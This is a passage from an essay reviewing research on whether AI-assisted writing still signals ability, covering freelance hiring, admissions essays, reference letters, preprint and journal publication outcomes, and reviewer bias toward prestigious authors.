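Slow writers gain the most from AI. An author who needs three times as long to write in a second language would spend 22 hours on each version and finish only one, with an average score of 0.5. With AI, her average would also be 0.95.

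This assumes that the author checks each version and can tell which is best, and that the versions are independent. A model's drafts tend to be alike, so 20 of them offer less choice than the calculation implies.

#### Judgement that needs exercise

Fourie's second model treats judgement as a stock that fades unless the author keeps using it:

next year's judgement = (1 − rate of fading) × this year's judgement + gains from practice.

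Authors build skill by putting a problem into their own words, revising, checking sources and getting feedback. Suppose an author has a skill level of 100 that fades by 10% a year, and her practice adds 10 a year, so she stays level. If she starts asking a model to frame her problems and her practice then adds only 4, she falls to 94 after one year and about 75 after five, and eventually approaches 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loss could go unnoticed at first, especially if her manuscripts keep getting better.

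The best evidence Fourie cites is from schools. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students, access to GPT-4 raised performance by 48%, but once students lost access they scored 17% below those who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised performance by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Fourie also cites a review of 56 school experiments in which writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations. A professor who has written 50 papers may lose much less by relying on a model than a teenager learning mathematics, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on scholars.

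If the model does apply to them, the problem with evidence gets worse. Fourie predicts that if weaker authors delegate more of the thinking, and certain other conditions hold, the gap between strong and weak authors' manuscripts will narrow while the gap in what they can do unaided widens. A hiring committee would then see smaller differences between applicants even as their abilities diverged.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey objected in 1985 to any attempt to separate writing from thinking, because authors discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, by writing it out. Fourie agrees that writing builds judgement in this way. But he assumes in his search model that easier drafting leaves the author's ability to choose between drafts unchanged, and he admits he can't fully answer McCloskey's doubts about this. He thinks the assumption is safest for routine text, such as a description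 of an established method, and weakest for an original argument.

#### The pull of the first draft

The third model concerns an author who reads a machine's draft before she has formed her own view. Fourie suggests that she will then judge every alternative partly by how much it resembles that draft:

perceived quality = true quality + bonus for resemblance + random error.

His example is a historian with a document that the familiar explanation can't account for. Suppose that explanation deserves a 6 and an unfamiliar rival a 7. If the model's draft gives the familiar explanation and resemblance adds 2 points to her rating, she will rate it 8 and choose it. If her ratings contained only random error, comparing more versions would still improve her choice on average, though by less than the winner's rating suggested. But the bonus for resemblance consistently favors the familiar explanation,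 so generating more drafts could make her choice worse by adding more familiar versions that beat a better rival.

An author who starts with a passable AI-written manuscript instead of a blank page may stop improving it too early. Improvements take effort now, but their benefits come later, and people tend to discount later benefits. If she counts those benefits at 70% of their value, she will make a change that takes 2 units of effort only if it is worth more than 2 / 0.7 ≈ 2.9 units. She will therefore skip changes worth between 2 and 2.9 units, even though they justify the effort.

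Fourie says that neither effect has been tested on scholars. In older experiments, engineers who saw an example design copied its features, including flaws they had been warned about. In a 2026 experiment with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci and colleagues provided a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public question. Participants' attitudes moved towards that side by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and warning them made no measurable difference. This experiment shows that suggested text can change a writer's opinion, but it doesn't show that a draft makes a scholar misjudge rival explanations.

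#### Keeping the practice

Fourie accepts that fluent prose is becoming weaker evidence of good research, but he doesn't want to make it hard to produce again. He recommends that authors write their own account of the problem, however roughly, before using AI for language and criticism. He describes this as a practice to test, and the nearest evidence is not encouraging. In an experiment on persuasive explanations of data, asking people to reason privately beforehand made the explanations only slightly less persuasive, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

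Students might also get the practice in other ways. Joe Cruz, whose September 2026 *New York Times* essay appears in Weinberg's *Mini-Heap* (2026), argues that students can still learn without independent writing. He wants courses built around debates, oral defences and group discussions, with classes small enough for these to work.

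## Hiring: does a written application still show who is able?

Even if effort in writing never deserved credit, a hiring committee needs to know how much it can still learn from an application. To measure this, researchers need records of the applications, whom employers chose, and how well those people did the work. Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them, keeps all three. Two groups of economists have used its records to compare applications before and after language models arrived.

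### Tailored applications on a freelance site

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Budgets ranged from $30 to $250. Each applicant named a price and wrote a short proposal, and employers could also see the worker's reviews and past jobs on the site. Galdin explains in Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

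To measure tailoring, the two economists had a language model answer nine questions about each proposal, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. These counted double, and a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got zero on them. The other four covered general qualities like relevant experience and clear English. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

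They measured effort as the time between a worker first opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this averaged about a minute and a half, but a given worker still wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by about $26. The proposal's general qualities, including clear English, had no significant effect of their own. These employers therefore seem to have valued evidence that the worker had engaged with the job more than polish, so the signal they lost was more than a test of fluency.

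Employers were also right to reward tailoring. Among workers who got the job, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. Much of that association disappeared once Galdin and Silbert controlled for effort.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 3.0 | 4.6 |
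| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star finish per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Galdin and Silbert estimate that the value employers placed on tailoring fell by about 42% after language models, although they summarise the results as employers no longer being willing to pay for it. The last row is stronger evidence of collapse, because tailoring no longer predicted how well the job went. Employers in 2024 were apparently still paying something for a signal that had become uninformative. Only hired workers have ratings, which could distort both figures, but the drop is too large to be chance.

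Proposal scores were more spread out than before, so proposals had not all become alike. Effort still predicted good work almost as well as it used to. But employers can't see how long a worker spent on a proposal, and among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring.

### A simulated market without the signal

The average job drew 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 29, and AI may also have changed how well people code or which jobs employers post. To separate these changes from the effect of losing written proposals as a signal of ability, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the writing from the model.

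Each worker in the model chooses a price and an amount of effort to maximise

chance of being hired × (price − cost of doing the job) − effort² / (2 × ease).

"Ease" is higher for workers who find it less burdensome to put effort into an application. A worker keeps adding effort until a little more would cost her as much as it is likely to bring in:

extra chance of being hired × (price − cost of doing the job) = effort / ease.

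The site's records contain prices and effort, and past hiring decisions show how each affects the chance of being hired. Galdin and Silbert use the prices to work out what the job would cost each worker, which leaves ease as the only unknown. Suppose two workers would each make $50 from a job, and another minute of effort would raise either one's chance of being hired by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 10 cents. If one stops after one minute and the other after three, the second must have three times the ease, so she counts as more able in the model.

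In this model, the economists therefore infer ability from how hard people worked on their applications rather than measuring it separately. The five-star ratings support the inference, but a slow, excellent programmer who hates writing proposals would appear to lack ability.

In these estimates, ability and tailoring had a correlation of 0.55. Country, reputation on the site and how soon the worker saw the job together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so an employer who could no longer trust the text had little other evidence of ability.

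In the simulated market, writing carries no information and nothing else has changed. Workers compete only on price, and employers judge each one by the average ability of people with similar records. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes, and employers on the real site still gave tailoring some weight in 2024.

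The averages hide large differences between workers who can afford to charge little and those who can't:

| Simulated change in how often employers hire | Lowest-cost fifth of workers | Highest-cost fifth of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of ability | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth of ability | +14% | +39% |

Able workers tend to need somewhat higher pay, so they lose out when employers give more weight to price. The average winning price falls by 5%, and employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less but hire less able people. Workers as a group gain 4% less from the market, even after counting the effort they save by not writing applications.

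The percentages would probably differ at a university, because applicants for a lectureship don't usually undercut each other on salary, which was one cause of the simulated shift. But a university also wouldn't pay less for a less able lecturer, so it would bear a loss that the freelance employers avoided.

### What employers turned to

Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same site in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, so their results are not fully independent of Galdin and Silbert's. They looked more closely at one change in April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter for the job. Employers could not see who had used it. The economists followed 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months and measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

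Using the tool raised the tailoring of letters by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most, so the tool narrowed the differences in tailoring that had made letters informative.

The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer to an applicant) then fell by 52%. The drop began within a month and was larger among employers who had hired on the site before. The link fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of those other writers were probably using ChatGPT, but employers still seem to have trusted all tailored letters less, including those that people had written themselves.

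Employers gave more weight to past work. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22%, which fits Wojtowicz and DeDeo's prediction that people without a track record would lose the most. Before ChatGPT, newcomers made up 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's data but sent only an eighth of the applications.

Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. They suggest that past reviews partly made up for the information lost from the letters. That may be true, but we can't tell from these steady figures. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled also barely changes, from 40.9% to 40.2%, even though the workers hired become less able. The steady completion rate is somewhat reassuring, though mediocre work would still count as completed.

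Spending about three more minutes editing an AI draft was associated with a 0.29-percentage-point higher chance of an offer, a large difference given the 0.44% average for letters written with the tool. Workers whose letters were well tailored before the tool existed also spent longer editing, and the data can't show whether the editing itself helped.

Employers' reactions are only indirect evidence of what a text can reveal. The experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tested this more directly by comparing evaluators' guesses about writers' expertise with their real expertise. When writers had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, which is a real loss but far from enough to make text useless. Evaluators also became more interested in evidence that costs more to obtain, such as background checks.

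### Better letters without more interviews

Some of the lost information may not have mattered much to hiring decisions. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*) reports two experiments with cover letters for graduate jobs.

In the first experiment, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies. The researchers randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company graded each letter without knowing about the experiment. Access to ChatGPT improved the overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and weaker letters improved most. Access did not significantly raise the recruiters' stated likelihood of inviting the student to an interview.

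The improvement was mostly in openings and closings. Recruiters' interview ratings depended more on clarity and the motivation section. Neither improved significantly, although students often asked ChatGPT for help explaining their motivation. Letters written with ChatGPT had 37% fewer language errors but used longer words and were harder to read.

The evidence that AI doesn't help applicants is weaker than it sounds. The recruiters rated hypothetical invitations, and there were so few students that the estimate is compatible with ChatGPT having more than doubled the odds of a higher interview rating or having cut them by a quarter. The students also used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in spring 2024. A current model that has read the student's CV and asked a few questions might write a much more convincing paragraph about motivation.

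In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 recruiters to grade five letters each, drawn from 12 the students had written. Some recruiters had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

Other recruiters knew for certain which letters were written with ChatGPT. They did not mark those letters down, but they were more likely to want to interview people who had written without it, especially when the letter was good. This suggests a strong letter still impresses a recruiter who knows the applicant wrote it alone. But the finding about good letters rests on just four, two written with ChatGPT and two without. A real recruiter would also need a way to know how the applicant wrote the letter.

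### Admissions essays

The evidence closest to doctoral admission comes from a master's programme. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) examined 7,462 applications made between 2020 and 2025 to a large public policy programme in the United States. Applicants had to write five essays and, from 2023, sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

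In the 2025 cycle, a commercial detector classed at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written, including 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The detector had flagged almost nothing from the years before ChatGPT, so false alarms are unlikely to explain much of this. Essays improved after ChatGPT, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays improved most.

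Yet applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for the rest of the application. A typical AI user sent two or three such essays, so the total difference was about 3.5 points. It rose to about 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, because better writing had offset part of the penalty. Before any adjustment, the gap was 7.7 points per essay, so most of it came from other differences between applicants. Differences the researchers couldn't measure may explain some of the remaining gap.

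The programme's staff could often recognise AI writing, although they did not screen essays with a detector. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, they would pick out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, if the detector classified the essays correctly. They did better than the recruiters in the Dutch study, perhaps because they were judging essays that AI had mostly written, while the students in that study could mix their own writing with ChatGPT's. Isley and colleagues also found that staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written than to others of similar quality.

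This penalty may do little to help a committee find able students. AI use was mostly unrelated to standardised test scores, so a reader who suspects AI use learns little about the ability those tests measure. The suspicion could help identify applicants who are willing to break a rule, which is a reasonable thing to care about. But the study did not follow students after admission, so it can't show whether essays ever predicted who would do well, or whether they do so less now.

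Asking applicants about their AI use may give a very different picture. *Integration of Large Language Models in Personal Statements for Neurosurgical Residency Applications* reports an anonymous survey of people who had interviewed for hospital training posts in neurosurgery. None of the 35 who replied said a model had written a major part of their statement, and 26% reported using one for minor edits. These are different applicants from those in the master's study, and 50 of the 85 people invited did not reply, but relying on self-reports would still be unwise.

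Such statements may also have counted for less than their wide use suggests. *Distinguishing Between AI-Generated and Human-Written Electronic Residency Application Service (ERAS) Personal Statements* cites figures showing that about three quarters of US hospital training programmes use the statement to choose whom to interview, and about half use it in their final ranking. But programme directors rank it among the least important factors in both decisions, according to Steele, Steratore and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Generated and Human-Written Personal Statements in Emergency Medicine*. If so, a programme that stopped trusting the statement would lose very little.

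### Faculty posts and doctoral places

None of these studies tested research statements for faculty posts, compared reference letters from before and after language models, or followed doctoral applicants. Any conclusion about these cases has to come from the freelance and admissions evidence, some of which applies better than the rest.

The result about tailoring carries over most directly to academic hiring. An academic cover letter has much the same purpose as a freelancer's proposal, and AI can now tailor either in seconds. Because committees can't tell which letters people wrote without help, they will probably discount those too, as the freelance employers apparently did.

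Research statements are less like freelancers' proposals, which took about a minute and a half on average and mostly showed that the worker had read the job post. A good research statement is meant to show years of knowledge. The experiments with GPT-3.5 suggest that AI improves the generic parts of a text more than the personal ones, but it would be risky to rely on that difference now that AI agents can choose a research problem and draft the paper. A committee may do better to judge whether the plan is good and look elsewhere in the file for evidence of whether the applicant could carry it out.

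An applicant for a faculty post has more ways to show ability than a freelancer does, including publications, referees and, if she is shortlisted, an interview and a job talk. The risk of overlooking an able applicant is greatest before the shortlist, when committees read hundreds of files quickly. If they respond as the freelance employers did, they will rely on track records, and someone whose best evidence was a thoughtful statement may never reach the interview.

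Many doctoral applicants are more like newcomers on the freelance site, because they often have no publications. Apart from the essay, a programme has mainly their grades, test scores and references. Cui, Dias and Ye also warn that first-time job seekers and college applicants have fewer other signals to fall back on when written applications lose their value. Doctoral programmes will therefore probably find it harder than faculty search committees to judge applicants as essays become less informative, unless they interview more people.

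Universities may also be slower to notice a problem. A freelance employer finds out within days or weeks whether the worker can do the job, while a department makes few appointments and may need years to judge each one. But fast feedback can't fully explain what happened on the site. Most employers there hire for one-off projects, and even those who had never hired before began to discount tailored letters soon after the tool appeared. Committee members who use language models themselves may also become suspicious without having made a bad appointment.

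#### Reference letters

A reference letter is useful if the referee knows the candidate's work and would be embarrassed to have recommended a weak one. Language models change neither condition, so a clear judgement from a referee the committee trusts should still be informative, even if a model drafted the letter.

A long, detailed recommendation letter once suggested that a busy professor thought the candidate worth an afternoon's work. It is weaker evidence now, because a model can produce one from a CV and a list of papers. Committees might therefore give more weight to claims that depend on the referee's own knowledge of the candidate, such as how she compares with earlier students or what she did when an experiment failed. A model can invent those too, but the referee has to sign them, and a committee member can call to check.

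*Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* looks at AI use in recommendation letters as well as personal statements. Finding that referees use AI would not show that their letters have become less informative. Testing for that would require comparing how well letters predicted candidates' later work before and after referees began using AI.

If letters keep their value better than statements, committees have a reason to rely on them more. That would favour applicants whose supervisors are well known to the committee, and an able student from an obscure department has little choice of referees.

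## Papers: does polished prose still go with good research?

Hiring committees that stop trusting research statements can turn to an applicant's publications. But reviewers had to judge those publications first, and they now read many papers written with a language model's help. In a December 2025 *Science* study, Kusumegi and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints to study how much more AI users write and whether complex prose still goes with good research.

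### Who writes more

The preprints were posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how the word choice changed. They treated a later abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was close enough to that of the rewrites, and counted its author as an AI adopter from then on.

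They followed about 169,000 authors from 2022 to mid-2024, leaving out core AI research because it was growing quickly anyway. The table shows how much adopters' monthly output rose relative to similar non-adopters.

| Rise in output after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

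Names and workplaces are only a rough guide to someone's first language, but the larger gains went to authors who probably found writing in English harder, as we would expect if English had been an obstacle for them.

The true gains may be smaller than measured. An author can be counted as an adopter only in a month when she posts a preprint, so recorded adoption will tend to coincide with busy periods. Someone who finishes a long project and posts three papers in one spring also has three chances of being flagged. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and don't claim that AI caused the whole increase, though they found some increase with every detection method and threshold they used.

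Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and no more famous. Their reference lists did not get narrower, which is mildly reassuring about their research, although a model can also suggest references that the author never reads.

### When complex prose became a bad sign

To measure prose, the researchers used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

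score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Easier text scores higher. An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43. Using longer words, with an average of 1.9 syllables, lowers the score to about 26. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the sign of the score and called the result writing complexity. They then checked whether each of more than 260,000 preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

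Among papers with no detected AI use, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication on all three servers, but among papers with detected AI use, it went with a lower chance. The AI-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average. The same reversal appeared for syllables per word alone, certain grammatical constructions and promotional language, and the main result held after adjustment for field and month.

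Preprint servers don't record how reviewers rated a paper, so the researchers also examined all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. They used the scores from about 28,000 reviews, instead of publication, as their measure of quality. Again, complex writing went with higher scores in papers without detected AI use and with lower scores in papers with it.

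A reviewer usually doesn't know which papers involved AI, so what she can learn from complex prose depends on the mix. Suppose plain papers have a 50% chance of publication whoever wrote them. Complex papers have a 60% chance if the author wrote them alone and 40% if AI helped, and 30% of unassisted papers are complex, compared with 60% of assisted ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the signal could change:

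| AI-assisted papers, out of 1,000 | Complex papers | Complex papers that reach publication |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 330 | 186 (56%) |
| 333 | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| 500 | 450 | 210 (47%) |

With 100 assisted papers, complex prose is a mildly good sign. When about a third of all papers are assisted, the reviewer learns nothing from it. By 500 it is a mildly bad sign, even though neither assisted nor unassisted writers have changed how they write.

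### Other explanations for the reversal

Publication is a poor measure of research quality here, because the editors and reviewers who decide what to publish also read the prose. If they dislike text that sounds machine-made, they will reject complex AI-assisted papers more often even when the research is sound. The ICLR scores have the same weakness. Kusumegi and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, such as whether other researchers could reproduce the results.

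Authors also chose whether to use AI, and those with weak results or little time may have relied on it most. Authors who heavily edited a model's draft probably escaped detection, so the "human" group includes some careful AI users. The comparison may therefore be partly between careless AI users and everyone else.

Complex wording may reflect precise technical description in a paper that a person wrote alone, but in an AI-assisted paper it may mostly show how much of the writing the author left to the model. The reversal would then show that heavy AI use goes with weaker papers, which is different from saying that elaborate prose has become a sign of bad research.

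The detector is also going out of date. *Beyond Via* (Geng, Dong and Poibeau, 2026) tracked words in arXiv abstracts up to early 2026 and found that newer models no longer use words once typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "intricate". A detector trained on GPT-3.5's output would miss many of today's assisted papers.

False alarms from AI detectors could distort comparisons by language background. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that seven widely used detectors labelled more than half of the English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13-year-olds. Kusumegi and colleagues used a different method, so this error rate doesn't apply to their study, but it is a reason for caution about the differences between groups of authors.

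### What one journal received

Unlike researchers who study preprints, the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* could see every paper submitted to them, including those they rejected. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They used Pangram, a commercial detector, to estimate how much of each abstract was written by AI. Pangram rated almost all abstracts from before ChatGPT as human-written, wherever the authors worked.

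The journal received 42% more submissions in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. Submissions with little or no AI writing fell, so AI-assisted papers accounted for the whole increase. The average Flesch readability score dropped by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. To handle the volume, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60. The volume has also prompted proposals to limit submissions.

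Papers with a lot of AI writing did much worse:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not visibly hurt a submission's chances. To separate AI writing from difficult writing, the editors adjusted for readability, the date, the handling editor and whether all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries. A fully AI-written abstract was still associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of rejection without review, while an abstract one standard deviation harder to read was associated with an increase of only about 2 points. Difficult prose therefore explains little of the higher rejection rate for AI-written abstracts.

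Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't recognise the text as AI-written and were responding to weak research. But admissions staff in the study by Isley, Gaebler and Goel could often recognise AI essays, so some bias against the prose itself is hard to rule out.

#### A new signal about authors

When the editors compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This comparison only covers authors who submitted more than once and whose AI use varied between papers. It suggests that authors who used AI heavily tended to be those whose papers editors would have rejected anyway, rather than that heavy AI use caused the rejections.

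If so, AI has weakened one signal and created another. Editors can currently learn something about an author from heavy AI writing in a management abstract, much as Munger expects careless authors to be recognizable by their prose. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest this may be because some authors turn to AI as a last resort for a weak paper, while others accept what the model writes without thinking hard about it. The signal will last only while careful authors use AI differently from careless ones and the difference is visible in the text.

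Pressure to publish seems to matter too. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Some schools' output in those journals then rose much more than others'. After ChatGPT's release, 48 of the schools with larger rises increased their submissions more than 48 matched schools did, by about one paper per school every ten months. All the extra submissions had AI scores above 15%. The difference was smaller when the editors excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong.

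#### Authors outside English-speaking countries

Teams working entirely outside English-speaking countries had a desk rejection rate 32 percentage points higher, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Topic, methods or theoretical framing may explain part of the gap. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI increased such authors' output the most, but at this journal there is no sign that it has made their papers more successful. This is discouraging for people who expect AI to remove the language penalty, although data from one management journal can't settle the question.

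#### The same score, read two ways

Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low Flesch readability score as a sign of bad writing, while Kusumegi and colleagues treat it as a sign of complexity, which was associated with publication in papers written without a language model. At *Organization Science*, submissions with harder-to-read abstracts were slightly more likely to be rejected.

The score can't show which reading is right, because it doesn't distinguish an exact technical term from a needlessly long word. It also doesn't measure everything people mean by polish. AI-written abstracts at the journal were harder to read, but they contained less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. A reviewer who likes direct sentences and one who likes short words could disagree about whether AI had improved the abstracts.

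### Papers since 2024

AI assistance is now so common that comparing assisted papers with unassisted ones is getting difficult. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.2 million biomedical papers. They projected how often words that models favour would have appeared without AI, then used the excess to calculate a minimum share of papers with AI help:

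share ≥ (observed frequency − expected frequency) / (1 − expected frequency).

In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with the 33% expected from the earlier trend. This implies that AI helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25% of them. By combining many such words and using full papers, the researchers estimated a figure of 89% for that month. This estimate may be somewhat too high if people have started to write like the models, or too low if they avoid the words best known as signs of AI.

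Across 2025, the share was 37% in English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Before 2023, the marker words, many of them uncommon, were much rarer in papers from non-English-speaking countries. They now appear at nearly the same rate in both groups, so readers can learn little from them about how well an author knows English.

Measured by Flesch scores, papers have become harder to read as AI use has grown. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) found that scores fell by about 18% on average across fields between 2020 and 2024, and fell faster after AI tools arrived. *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (Askitas, 2025) found an abrupt drop of about 2.5 points in economics working papers after March 2023.

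*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI assistance was not simply a marker of lower quality. However, the articles came from an index of the medical literature, so the comparison leaves out papers that were never indexed.

#### Have reviewers stopped rewarding long words?

Zheng (2026) tested this in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, using 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. Both the submissions and the reviewers changed over those years, so Zheng compared the human scores with AI reviews of the same papers. One family of models wrote all the AI reviews in early 2025 from the same prompt, so any change in how those reviews rewarded long words must have come from the papers.

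In 2018, human reviewers gave scores 0.142 standard deviations higher to abstracts that used one standard deviation more long, non-specialist words. By 2025 the difference was −0.015, or roughly zero. For the AI reviewer, it barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. If human reviewers hand their work to an AI, authors may still get higher scores for elaborate vocabulary, which people no longer reward. More than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science* show some AI use, though Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that such reviews changed the journal's decisions.

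Zheng interprets the change among human reviewers as a response to AI making polished prose easy to produce, but the timing fits poorly. The figure for human reviewers had already dropped to 0.018 for the 2020 conference, then recovered to 0.080 for 2022 and dropped again to 0.015 for 2023. Zheng dates the 2023 reviews to after ChatGPT's release, but Liang dates them to before it. If Liang is right, reviewers had largely stopped rewarding long words before they could have seen a paper written with ChatGPT.

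Another analysis of ICLR, *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), had different results. It found that papers with easier prose were accepted slightly more often up to 2023, while those with a harder, professional tone and short sentences did better in 2024 and 2025. When Zheng repeated the analysis on abstracts, the earlier relationship reversed and the later one disappeared. None of these studies separates AI-assisted papers from the others, as Kusumegi and colleagues did, which may explain some of the disagreement.

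A simpler explanation is that prose never mattered much at this conference. In Zheng's data, four features of the abstract's text together explained about 2% of the variation in human review scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025, so reviewers lost little information as the signal weakened. However, abstracts reveal less than whole papers, and clarity of argument is harder to measure than syllable counts.

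### Falling back on pedigree

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers who can't trust prose may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. Authors outside well-known, English-speaking universities would then lose some of the benefit they have gained from AI.

Reviewers respond to reputation when they can see it. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes a field experiment by Huber and colleagues in which reviewers assessed the same finance manuscript. Of those who saw only an unknown author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether reviewers now rely on reputation more.

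ICLR hides authors' names, but many authors post a preprint that reveals them. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) studied 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. At equal scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted. The gap was 3.4 points where a preprint revealed the authors and 0.2 points where none did.

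This gap would support the warning only if it widened as AI spread. Before adjustment for scores, it shrank from 10.5 points in 2021 to 9.3 in 2024 and 3.4 in 2025. At equal scores, it was 2.8 points at the 2026 conference, which is larger than in the earlier data and less likely to be due to chance, but one year is too little to establish a trend.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the conference holds less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If it did, their accepted papers should do better afterwards, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that they received fewer citations than papers with the same scores from top institutions. Fame also attracts citations, so this finding doesn't rule out a higher standard. The decision-makers may be using the institution as a fairly accurate guess at quality, which would still disadvantage a good paper from an obscure department.

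Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, analysed more than 18,000 submissions to the 2026 conference. Papers from higher-standing institutions received higher ratings even when no preprint had revealed the authors' names, perhaps because the papers were better. When a preprint had revealed the names, the gap in ratings between the lowest- and highest-standing institutions was wider by 0.06 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale. This effect is small, but it was concentrated near the borderline, where a fraction of a point can decide the outcome. Authors choose whether to post a preprint, so their confidence in the paper may explain some of the effect.

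AI reviewers also favor prestigious authors. Zhao and colleagues gave five models the same manuscripts with different descriptions of the author, and four of the models rated the work 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a famous senior researcher instead of a little-published one. *Prestige over merit* (2025) also found that an AI reviewer gave identical papers lower quality scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions, in every field tested. A journal that uses AI to handle its extra submissions would need to hide the names from the AI as well.

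Even then, an overloaded journal can change how much pedigree matters to readers, according to a model in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026). Suppose expert reviewers can read only one paper in four, and judge those perfectly. If the journal rejects the rest unread, it rejects many good papers, so readers still have reason to consider who wrote a rejected paper. If half of the papers from famous departments are good, and a fifth of those from elsewhere, Fourie's formulas imply that 43% of the rejected papers from famous departments are good, compared with 16% of those from elsewhere.

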